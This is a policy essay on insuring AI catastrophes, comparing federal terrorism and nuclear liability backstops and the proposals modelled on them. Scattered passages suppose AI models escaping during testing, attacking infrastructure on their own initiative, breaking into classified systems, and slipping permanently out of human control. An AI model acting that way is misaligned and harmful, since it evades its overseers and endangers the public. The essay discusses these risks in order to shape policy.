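Before September 11, 2001, ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism because they did not exclude it. Insurers charged nothing extra for it, much as they do for silent AI cover today. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, including claims for lost business income, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers reimbursed them for about two thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies.

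The remaining cover was far more expensive. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005), in *Terrorism Insurance 2005*, give the example of Chicago's O'Hare airport, which had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. The price per dollar of cover had risen more than 270-fold, although nobody could say how much more likely an attack on the airport had become.

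Lenders often refuse to finance a building that lacks insurance, so Congress feared that construction would stall. In November 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on terms that don't differ materially from the rest of the policy. It does not set a price, and businesses can usually decline the offer. In return, the Treasury repays insurers for part of what a terrorist attack costs them.

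Congress meant the program to last three years, while insurers gathered the data and capital to manage without it. It has since extended the program four times. The Treasury has never certified an attack or paid an insurer under the act.

### From an attack to a federal payment

The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out the current terms. After an attack, insurers pay their customers as usual and then apply to the Treasury for a share:

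1. The Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. It must have caused at least $5 million in insured losses.
2. Certified attacks must cost the whole insurance industry more than $200 million in a calendar year. This is the program's trigger.
3. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the kinds of insurance in the program.
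4. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Once the industry's insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, federal payments stop. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing more either.
6. In later years the Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in covered premiums last year and now has a $1 billion loss from a certified attack. Its deductible is $200 million. It also pays 20% of the remaining $800 million, or $160 million, so it pays $360 million in all and the Treasury pays $640 million. If D is the deductible and L is a loss larger than D, the general rule is:

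insurer's payment = D + 20% × (L − D)

The table applies the rule to the same insurer, assuming the industry has passed the $200 million trigger.

| Insurer's loss | Insurer pays | Treasury pays | Insurer's cost if the loss grows by $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | $1 |
| $1 billion | $360 million | $640 million | 20 cents |
| $2 billion | $560 million | $1.44 billion | 20 cents |
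| Any loss above the deductible, once the industry's total passes $100 billion | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing |

Policyholders bear any insured losses above the cap. If losses came to $200 billion, half would go unpaid unless Congress voted more money.

Small insurers have a different problem, because their losses can exceed their deductibles without the industry's total reaching the trigger. An insurer with $100 million in premiums has a deductible of only $20 million, but if it alone were hit with a $150 million loss, the Treasury would pay nothing and the insurer might fail. Webel (2025) told a House subcommittee in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that the trigger matters little to the largest 60 or so insurers, whose deductibles already exceed it.

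The surcharge depends on how much the industry has already borne. The law sets a target for this, which for 2025 was $53.3 billion or the total insured loss, whichever was smaller. If insurers' own payments fall short of the target, the Treasury must collect:

surcharge = 140% × (target − insurers' own payments)

If insurers pay $30 billion of a $50 billion attack and the Treasury pays $20 billion, the shortfall is $20 billion and the Treasury must collect $28 billion. If insurers pay $45 billion of a $100 billion attack and the Treasury pays $55 billion, the shortfall is $8.3 billion and the Treasury must collect $11.6 billion, which leaves taxpayers with $43.4 billion of the cost. The Treasury may recover more through an optional surcharge, but the surcharge can't exceed 3% of premiums, or about $9.4 billion a year at 2024 volumes.

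After a mid-sized attack, the program therefore works like an expensive emergency loan to the industry. The industry receives money it doesn't have to repay only after the largest attacks. Webel notes that the Treasury must finish the compulsory collection by September 2029, a deadline that matches the ten-year window the Congressional Budget Office used to estimate the cost of the last extension. Money collected within that window offsets money spent within it, which lowers the program's estimated cost.

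### How free reinsurance changes the premium

If the insurer in the example has a 0.5% chance each year of that $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $5 million a year, of which the insurer bears $1.8 million and the Treasury $3.2 million. The Treasury charges nothing for covering its part, while a private reinsurer would charge at least $3.2 million a year.

The effect on capital is much larger. If capital costs 8% a year and the insurer holds enough to pay its share of the loss, its premium is about $85 million without the backstop and about $31 million with it. Expected federal payments account for only $3.2 million of the $54 million difference. The rest is the cost of capital that the insurer no longer needs to hold, because the Treasury can borrow after the attack. Much of that is a real saving, though taxpayers now carry a risk that investors would have wanted payment for.

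The surcharge depends little on who was at risk. In the $50 billion attack above, it would total $28 billion, or about 9% of one year's premiums in the program. A store in rural Nebraska that pays $20,000 a year for commercial insurance would owe about $1,800 in total, even if it had turned down terrorism cover. The Treasury can vary the surcharge by region and type of insurance. But a landlord who had paid for guards and barriers would owe the same percentage as a neighbor who had not, so the prospect of a surcharge gives neither a reason to take precautions.

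Insurers also have less reason to reward those precautions. Suppose barriers around an office tower cost $50,000 a year and reduce expected insured losses by $100,000. If all those losses fall within the insurer's deductible, the insurer saves the full $100,000 and could offer a discount that pays for the barriers. If they all lie above it, the insurer saves only $20,000, and a discount of that size would not persuade the landlord. The program therefore reduces the reward most for precautions against the largest attacks, as policy limits do.

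Society doesn't always lose when landlords take fewer precautions, because terrorists choose their targets. If one landlord installs barriers, attackers may pick the tower next door, and the landlord ends up paying to move the harm instead of preventing it. Cheap insurance discourages this kind of spending. This argument applies poorly to AI. A terrorist who gets no help from one developer's model might turn to a rival's, but a developer that keeps its own agents from escaping doesn't make another company's agents more likely to escape.

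Captives can exploit the deductible because it depends on premiums, not on the amount insured. A captive that collected $5 million in premiums and insured its parent's $1 billion building would have a deductible of $1 million. If an attack destroyed the building and the industry's losses passed the trigger, the Treasury would pay $799 million. Warshawsky, in *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*, wants special rules to stop captives from exploiting the federal reinsurance. An AI program that copied TRIA's deductible would give developers an incentive to exploit it the same way.

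### Take-up, price and moral hazard

The best data come from the Treasury, which has required insurers to report on terrorism cover every year since 2017. Between 60% and nearly 80% of commercial policyholders have this cover, depending on the measure. The Federal Insurance Office found some recent decline in take-up, which it said might reflect general changes in the insurance market or buying decisions that its data could not explain.

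When insurers list a separate price for terrorism cover, they usually charge 2.5% to 3% of the total premium. About a third of the cover has no listed price. From 2003 through 2025, insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion for terrorism cover, roughly enough to pay for one more attack on the scale of September 11.

More than two decades without a certified attack have probably done more to lower prices than the terms of the federal cover. In 2003, the median price was more than 7% of the property premium. The deductible was then 7% of premiums, and insurers paid only 10% of losses above it. On those terms, the insurer in the worked example would have paid $163 million instead of $360 million. Its share has more than doubled since then, while the price has fallen by more than half. The price figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough.

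In *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky compared how widely insurers spread their terrorism cover, which has a federal backstop, and their ordinary property cover, which has none. They found that terrorism cover was much less diversified and called this "tentative evidence for moral hazard" among insurers. An insurer that bears only 20 cents of each extra dollar of losses has less reason to avoid insuring many towers in one district.

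This evidence is tentative because demand for terrorism cover may cluster in a few city centers, in which case insurers' policies would cluster there with or without TRIA. The comparison also concerns where insurers took on risk and does not show that their customers took fewer precautions.

Evidence from large American companies suggests that the Treasury could charge a modest amount for its cover without losing many of them as customers, though smaller businesses might behave differently. Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, found that large companies' demand for terrorism cover responded less to price than their demand for ordinary property cover did. They studied 1,808 companies and estimated supply and demand together because prices and purchases affect each other. A company that pays $1 million for its insurance might pay $30,000 of that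 for terrorism cover, so doubling the price of that cover would raise its whole bill by only 3%.

### The case for the program

Terrorism cover became widely available again after 2002, and by most accounts the backstop is an important reason. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2025 that without a loss-sharing program insurers would probably limit their cover or leave some markets. GAO relied partly on what insurers said, and they have an interest in free reinsurance, but their behavior during a lapse supports their claims. When Congress let the program expire for 12 days at the end of 2014, terrorism exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026).

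A 12-day lapse is too short to show what the market would look like after several years without TRIA. A Cato Institute article questioned whether the original intervention was justified, noting that reinsurers had also pulled back after Hurricane Andrew. They later returned. American insurers now have about twice the inflation-adjusted surplus they had in early 2002, and about a quarter of the separate terrorism policies sold in 2024 fell outside the federal program. Some cover would probably survive without TRIA, but it might be scarce where buyers most wanted it.

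The program also settles in advance who pays, which the government had to improvise in September 2001. Within eleven days of the attacks, Congress passed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in aid and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage and created a public fund for victims, which eventually paid out about $7 billion. The airlines paid no deductible and had paid nothing for the protection. TRIA at least makes insurers pay first and sets rules for how the Treasury recovers its money.

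A backstop could even strengthen a developer's incentives if it let insurers sell much larger policies. The developer in the earlier example has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm and a 0.02% chance of causing $5 trillion. Suppose several insurers sold it a $100 billion policy because the Treasury would pay 80% of their losses above a combined deductible of $1 billion. The table shows how much the developer's premium would fall if it halved each risk and insurers passed on the whole drop in their expected payout.

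| Halving the yearly chance of | $1 billion policy, no backstop | $100 billion policy, with backstop | $100 billion policy, no backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 billion loss | $1 million | $10.8 million | $50 million |
| A $5 trillion loss | $0.1 million | $2.1 million | $10 million |

The backstop removes almost four fifths of the reward for safety that a fully private $100 billion policy would provide, but nobody sells such a policy to an AI developer. Compared with the $1 billion policy, which is already larger than OpenAI's reported cover, the backstop makes the reward about 11 times as large for the smaller disaster and 21 times as large for the $5 trillion catastrophe. For that catastrophe, the reward would still be less than half a percent of the $500 million in expected harm averted each year.

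### Where reauthorization stands

The program is due to expire on December 31, 2027. The House passed a bill to extend it, H.R. 7128, by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). The Senate approved its own bill, S. 4395, without opposition on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

Both bills would extend the program until 2034 with the same deductible and federal share. The House bill, as approved in committee, would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029 and require the Treasury to give notice of its progress in deciding whether to certify an attack. The House majority leader then scheduled the Senate's version for a vote on December 8, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026).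 If the House passes it unchanged, it goes to the president.

Under either bill, insurers would still pay no premium for the backstop. If either passed, a program that Congress created for three years would last at least 32. A temporary backstop for AI could also last much longer than planned.

### Whether an AI-caused loss would qualify

The Treasury could certify some attacks that involved AI, but not an AI accident. TRIA covers violent or dangerous acts that an individual or group commits in order to coerce the American public or influence the government. The damage must generally occur in the United States, and the act can't be part of a war that Congress has declared.

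This definition could cover a terrorist group's use of an AI model to shut down a power grid, but not a faulty model update that shut down the same grid, because nobody intended to coerce anyone. It would probably also exclude an attack by a criminal gang that wanted only a ransom. If an AI system attacked the grid on its own initiative, the Treasury would have to treat the system as an "individual" for the attack to qualify, and nothing in the definition suggests that the Treasury could do so.

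Even after certification, the Treasury reimburses insurers only for what they owe under their policies. The program excludes professional liability insurance, which often covers claims over faulty software and advice, but it includes many cyber policies under guidance the Treasury issued in 2016. Most commercial property policies exclude damage from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological causes, so a business harmed by an AI-designed pathogen might have no claim.

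The new AI exclusions could have the same result. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, so an exclusion for all AI losses would presumably also apply to those caused by a terrorist attack. The backstop would then have no insured AI losses to reimburse.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that most cyber incidents American companies experience probably cannot count as terrorism. It recommends a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber losses, triggered by total losses instead of the attacker's motive. Such a trigger would suit AI accidents better than TRIA's. The foundation also notes that insurers had stopped selling terrorism insurance by 2002, whereas they do sell cyber insurance but fear one event that hits everybody. AI insurance has both problems, since many insurers are excluding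 AI while the rest worry about shared models.

### The yearly data call

The Treasury also uses the program to find out what insurers could lose. Each year the Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate the losses on their own policies. Only insurers with less than $10 million in eligible premiums are exempt. At least 90% of the relevant companies respond, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want the government to run the same exercise for AI.

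In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers receive the exact coordinates of the crash and must estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims. They then work out how much would fall within their deductibles, how much they would share with the Treasury and how much the Treasury would pay. An outside company combines the answers so that officials see only anonymous totals. One past scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced losses of more than $240 billion, at least $140 billion above the program's cap.

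An AI version might describe a flaw that makes one company's model leak customers' data for three months. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears and reveal neglected dangers. They argue that insurers have skills that war-game designers lack, because insurers estimate losses for a living and have money at stake. The exercise would be cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The closest existing work is the Federal Insurance Office's modeling of cyber risks, which includes an estimate of what 61 insurers would lose if ransomware struck a widely used operating system.

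An AI data call would be harder to run than the terrorism one. An insurer knows the address of every building it covers, so it can count those near a crash, but few insurers know which AI models their customers use. The first year of an AI data call might mostly show how little insurers know about this, though they could then start asking their customers. The estimates would also cover only insured losses, so if insurers had excluded AI from their policies, a catastrophe that cost society trillions of dollars could appear as a small number. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that AI disasters might set off others around the world, which no single scenario would capture.

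Unlike a backstop, the exercise promises nobody any money, so the government could adopt it without weakening anyone's reason to be careful.

### Rescues that nobody has promised

A developer that expects the government to rescue it has free cover even without a written program. In a November 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he expected the government to end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI, though not by writing policies. The same week, OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a federal backstop for the loans that pay for its chips, then said the company was not seeking one. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that his earlier remark was about catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout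 for AI.

Altman's prediction and his denial are compatible, because a government can pay the victims of a disaster without saving the company that caused it. Paying victims does little to make a developer careless if the government then collects what it can from the developer, but saving the developer could make it more careless. In 2001 Congress paid victims and also helped the airlines. Even if a government refuses in advance to save a developer, a later government may still save it, particularly if hospitals and the military have come to depend on its models.

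The prospect of a rescue could weaken the strongest financial incentive a rich developer has. In the earlier example, halving the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe is worth $200 million a year to owners with $2 trillion in shares to lose. If they believe there is a 50% chance that the government would step in and preserve the shares' full value, the same reduction in risk is worth only $100 million. Assuming full value is generous, since the AIG rescue left shareholders with only about a fifth of the company. But even the prospect of a partial rescue would reduce the incentive by more than the $2.1 million saving on a $100 billion government-backed policy would add to it.

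Lenders and computing suppliers who expected the government to keep a developer in business would also ask fewer questions about its safety before extending credit. Unlike insurers under TRIA, neither they nor the developer would face a deductible, a cap or a later surcharge. A written backstop could set some of those terms in advance, but investors would still hope for a rescue unless they believed that Congress would stop paying at the cap.

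## Public backstops in layers, on the nuclear model

The terrorism program starts spending public money once an insurer's losses pass its deductible, which can happen long before the industry runs short of money. Under the American nuclear system, the operator's insurers pay first, then the owners of every large reactor contribute, and only after that does Congress consider paying. Several proposals would copy this order for AI because it leaves more of the loss with the industry. But the nuclear system also caps what the industry can owe, so the price again leaves out most of the harm from the largest disasters.

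### Who pays after a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, electric utilities refused to build nuclear plants without a limit on their possible losses. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability at $560 million. Private insurers supplied $60 million of cover, and the government promised the remaining $500 million.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal money with industry payments that grew with every new reactor. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its license, the industry could cover the original $560 million alone. That effectively ended the federal promise for large reactors, according to a draft report to Congress that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chairman Hanson approved in the attached *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021).

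The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current order of payment:

1. The operator's insurers pay up to $500 million. This cover applies to the whole site, however many reactors it has.
2. The owners of all 95 participating reactors share the losses above that, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
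3. If claims seem likely to exceed both amounts, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether to provide more.

After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would owe $100 million per reactor. The owners would have about four years to pay, because the law limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor a year. Congress can advance the money to victims and collect it from the owners later, with interest.

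The current rules, in the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, require each owner to show the NRC every year that it could pay. An owner can do this with, for example, a letter of credit, government securities in escrow or enough spare cash flow. If the owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property and eventually cancel its license. A mutual of AI developers would need similar powers to be sure of collecting from its surviving members.

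The promise of federal money is much vaguer. For losses above the cap, the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* commits Congress to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. The president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap. But the law names no source of money, and Congress could raise it by taxing reactor owners, so the term "federal backstop" overstates how certain federal money is.

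### One liable company and a cap

Reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they also lose most of their legal defenses, including the defense that they were not at fault. This strict liability, channeled to one company, means that if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, victims would not have to prove who was careless or work out which company to pursue.

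Channeling also helps insurers. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer won't discover that thousands of its ordinary policies cover them, as it might with AI. The insurers that cover nuclear liability sell it through a single pool and know the most they could owe at each site. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the limit. Insurers told Trout that AI catastrophe cover might cost 6% to 10% of its limit, at least 27 times the nuclear rate.

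The industry pays nothing for damage beyond the $16.3 billion cap. If an accident did $100 billion of damage to the public, the industry would pay about 16% of it. A safety measure that reduced the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion would not reduce that payment.

The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, have exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that the American cap would be $47.8 billion in a similar case. The draft that Hanson approved includes a concession that some unlikely accidents could exceed the industry's cover.

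Critics call the cap a subsidy because, without it, owners would have to insure against the excess or risk paying it themselves. If each reactor had a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a $100 billion accident, the expected harm above the cap would be about $840,000 per reactor a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $8.4 million. Published estimates vary even more. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

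Trout and colleagues note that the system has so far made the government a small profit from operators' fees. It may still be a subsidy, because people living near reactors and future taxpayers bear the risk above the cap.

### What Three Mile Island tested

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American nuclear plant, cost the liability insurers about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, and some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

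Cleaning up the plant cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the liability insurers paid. The NRC later required operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, because it feared they might be unable to pay for a cleanup.

The accident is good evidence that private insurers can compensate people quickly when they can afford the claims. It did not test the rest of the system, because the claims used only about half of the private cover. No American accident has yet required a payment from the other reactor owners or a decision by Congress on losses above the cap.

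### How the order of layers changes incentives

An AI insurance program could share losses the way the nuclear or terrorism program does. Suppose one of five AI developers causes a disaster. Under the nuclear model, its insurers pay the first $0.5 billion, all five developers share the next $20 billion equally, and the government pays the rest. Under the terrorism model, the developer's insurers pay a $0.5 billion deductible and 20% of losses above it, until total losses reach $100 billion.

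| Loss | Private payment, nuclear order | Private payment, terrorism order |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $50 billion | $20.5 billion | $10.4 billion |
| $5 trillion | $20.5 billion | $20.4 billion |

The nuclear order makes private companies pay far more for losses in the middle of the range than the terrorism order does. In the running example, a developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing the $50 billion loss. Halving that chance would save private payers $20.5 million a year under the nuclear order and $10.4 million under the terrorism order. Halving the 0.02% chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe would save them only about $2 million under either order, although it would avert $500 million of expected harm.

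Under the nuclear order, most of the savings from reducing the risk would go to the developer's rivals. The developer would pay only $4 billion of the $20 billion pool, so halving the chance of the $50 billion loss would save it and its insurers $4.5 million a year and save its four rivals $16 million. The $4.5 million is less than half of what the developer could save under the terrorism order if its insurers passed on the full reduction. With 95 reactors in the pool, an even larger share of the savings goes to others, because the owner of a single reactor pays about 1% of the pooled losses from its own accident.

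The nuclear model therefore works only if the rest of the industry can make a careless member improve. Nuclear operators do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and its peer reviews. Trout recounts that the institute once got a power company's top executives fired by sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC. AI developers have no body with comparable power.

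A cap could make a rich developer less careful than it would be with no program. A developer with $200 billion and no cap would have to pay for the whole $50 billion loss, so halving the chance of that loss would be worth $50 million a year. Under the nuclear order, the saving to the developer and its insurers falls to $4.5 million. For the $5 trillion catastrophe, the saving falls from $20 million to $450,000. A start-up with $1 billion would become more careful, since the program would more than quadruple what it stood to lose.

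Trout partly anticipates this problem in his argument for a cap. He points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above that limit does not weaken the company's incentives if insurance is compulsory. But for a developer as rich as Anthropic, the cap would now have to be well above $200 billion, at least four times the largest loss that Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover.

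He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. But a policy's limit already caps what the insurer can lose, so the law could require $20.5 billion of cover and still leave the developer liable for the rest of the harm. A rich developer would then still have a reason to be careful. Developers would object that one accident could ruin them, the fear that kept utilities out of nuclear power in the 1950s. But AI developers have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without such a cap.

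### Four versions for AI

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid. In *Reinsuring AI* (2025), Stetler proposes compulsory insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. Trout and colleagues outlined layers of private and public cover in July 2026, and CSIS later recommended a federal backstop.

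| Proposal | Who pays first | Size of the private layers | When public money starts | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | The developer's compulsory insurance, from pooled insurers or a mutual | Up to a cap well above what developers could pay themselves | When risks are strictly uninsurable | Monitoring and safety guidance from insurers |
| Stetler | Compulsory liability insurance, with an industry pool for recurring losses | Set by type of loss: the pool takes losses short of a catastrophe | In rare, extreme events | Eligibility rules that can change as AI does |
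| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers, then possibly a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds | Proportions are only illustrative | When losses exceed the private layers | Possible security and disclosure rules, set in return for the backstop |
| CSIS | Private cover, then an industry pool | Roughly $500 million, then low tens of billions | After an official certifies a defined kind of model failure with large enough losses | Outside verification, as a separate recommendation |

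CSIS presents its dollar figures as a sketch of "what an AI version might look like" and credits them to Trout and colleagues, apparently by mistake. Trout and colleagues' layers of about $500 million and $13 billion describe the nuclear system, and they label the proportions of their AI tower illustrative. They also say that private markets could bear AI catastrophes in the low tens of billions. CSIS's other figure may come from that estimate, but it refers to total private capacity, not the size of an industry pool.

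CSIS adds that the precise figures matter less than putting federal money above the industry's, but the figures determine how much developers stand to lose. If five developers shared a $15 billion pool equally, each would risk $3 billion, or 1.5% of what a $200 billion developer is worth. Congress could copy the nuclear model's order of layers and still set the pool too low to influence the richest developers.

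Reactor owners pay into the nuclear pool only when an accident exceeds the operator's insurance, whereas Stetler's pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. If federal reinsurance took over once a loss became catastrophic, developers would not share the cost of one another's worst accidents and would have much less reason to police one another.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare its proposed backstop now but wait for better data on AI incidents before putting it into effect. It argues that if AI proves insurable, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. This argument counts only the government's payments, and a standing promise to pay could still lead lenders and developers to take more risk, even if no catastrophe followed.

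Trout and colleagues argue that the government could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so a written promise of help would at least let it demand something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or payments from developers. They also suggest that the government share summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks. Private insurers could not run those tests themselves, but the scores could help them distinguish between developers with similar records of everyday accidents.

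As its main safety measure, CSIS proposes that licensed organizations check AI systems against measurable standards. A draft bill in Congress would require large developers to undergo such checks every six months. Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as companies did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license, and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of licensed verifiers and paid for CSIS's research. CSIS says each of its recommendations can stand alone, so Congress could adopt the backstop without the checks.

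### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear accident happens at a known place, and its victims can sue in the federal court for that district. A fault in an AI model might harm thousands of businesses in many countries over several months. Reactors in different states seldom fail together, but insurers cannot protect themselves from a shared AI fault by spreading their policies across regions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) sees the same problem in cyber insurance.

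A program based on the nuclear order would also have to define what counts as a single accident. Suppose a faulty model costs 10,000 businesses $1 million each. If the law treats this as one event, the developer's insurers pay $500 million and the industry pool pays the other $9.5 billion. If it treats each loss as a separate event, each falls far below $500 million and the pool pays nothing. The developer's insurers and rivals would have opposite interests in that decision and might spend years in court, so CSIS wants Congress to define the trigger in advance.

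Channeling liability is harder to justify for AI too. In nuclear power, liability falls on the company that runs the reactor and can shut it down. An AI developer is more like the company that supplied the reactor, which the law protects from liability. The proposals to channel liability to AI developers reverse this arrangement. Trout justifies this by arguing that developers can prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act more independently and customers understand them less.

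That is convincing for a model that escapes during testing, but less so for a hospital that gives an AI agent unnecessary access to its medication system. If the developer owed all the damages, the hospital would have less reason to limit that access. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability usually governs only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still seek repayment from the hospital. This would protect victims without excusing the hospital, but would bring back some of the litigation that channeling is meant to avoid.

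Licensing is the other large difference. A reactor cannot legally operate without a license, and its owner must maintain enough financial protection to keep that license. The NRC also knows where every reactor is and who owns it. AI developers do not need an operating license, and someone who steals a copy of a model can run it elsewhere. A payment system for AI could start with the few developers that matter most, but it would need a new legal power to stop those that refused to join.

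### Whether the government could still pay

The US government could probably finance compensation for a $5 trillion catastrophe if the economy kept working. Five trillion dollars is close to a year of federal revenue, and Congress provided about $4.6 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. Borrowing $5 trillion at 4% would cost $200 billion a year in interest.

The government could find the economic damage harder to afford than the compensation. If the catastrophe also reduced federal revenue by 10%, the government would lose more than $500 billion a year, over twice the interest on the new debt. The government therefore also faces wrong-way risk. AI investment accounted for more than a percentage point of American growth in 2025, according to estimates cited by Trout and colleagues, so a disaster that ended the boom would reduce tax revenue just as victims needed help.

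Ireland shows that a government can promise more than it can pay. In 2008 it guaranteed bank debts worth more than twice the country's annual output, and two years later it needed a rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. The United States is in a stronger position because it borrows in a currency it controls. It could always create the dollars it had promised, but they would buy less if the disaster had left much less to buy.

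Many victims could also live in countries that have no leading AI developer to charge and cannot borrow on that scale. A treaty helps compensate victims of nuclear accidents across borders, but it would add at most about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

Even a solvent government might be unable to send the money. Trout and colleagues report that the head of the National Security Agency told senators about a demonstration in which Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A hostile AI system with those abilities might disable the government's payment systems or destroy the records needed to identify victims. Backup systems and paper checks could help after a cyberattack, but not after a permanent loss of control to AI systems that kept attacking.

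For catastrophes short of that, the government can pay victims far more than insurers or developers could. But that does not make a developer careful unless the developer expects to bear some of the cost. The Price-Anderson Act leaves Congress free to tax reactor owners for losses above the cap. A similar tax on AI developers would come after the catastrophe, when they might have little money left to pay it.

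## Charging developers before a catastrophe happens

If a government charges AI developers before a catastrophe, it can collect while they still have money, and it can base the charge on harm that no insurer could cover. The main difficulty is deciding how much to charge for a disaster that has never happened.

### A fee for each large training run

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would make every developer buy an indemnity from the government before training a model above a set size. The indemnity would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large for private insurers. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a survey of experts would supply the probability. In its simplest form:

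fee = probability of the disaster × harm it would do

The developer in the running example has a 0.02% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. If it trains one large model a year, its fee for that risk is $1 billion. Halving the risk would save it $500 million a year, which equals the expected harm averted. The same precaution would save it $100,000 on a private policy with a $1 billion limit.

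The fee rewards safety only if it falls when a particular developer becomes safer. Trout criticizes the old federal indemnity fees for nuclear plants because the government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. His own design could have the same flaw. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size, whoever trains it. Two developers with models of equal size would then pay the same, even if only one had secured its test environment. Experts could instead give an estimate for each developer, but as outsiders they would need to know a lot about what happens inside each company.

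### Paying experts to be honest

Nobody could check afterward who had estimated the chance of extinction correctly, so the government cannot reward experts for being right. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn money if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

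Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a certain model has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster within a year, and pays $1,000 per point:

| Answer | Experts who gave it | Average prediction | Score: log₂(actual ÷ predicted) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | +0.68 | $680 |
| No | 60% | 75% | −0.32 | −$320 |

The experts who said yes earn money even though most of the group disagreed with them. Experts can also earn a separate payment for accurately predicting the others' answers.

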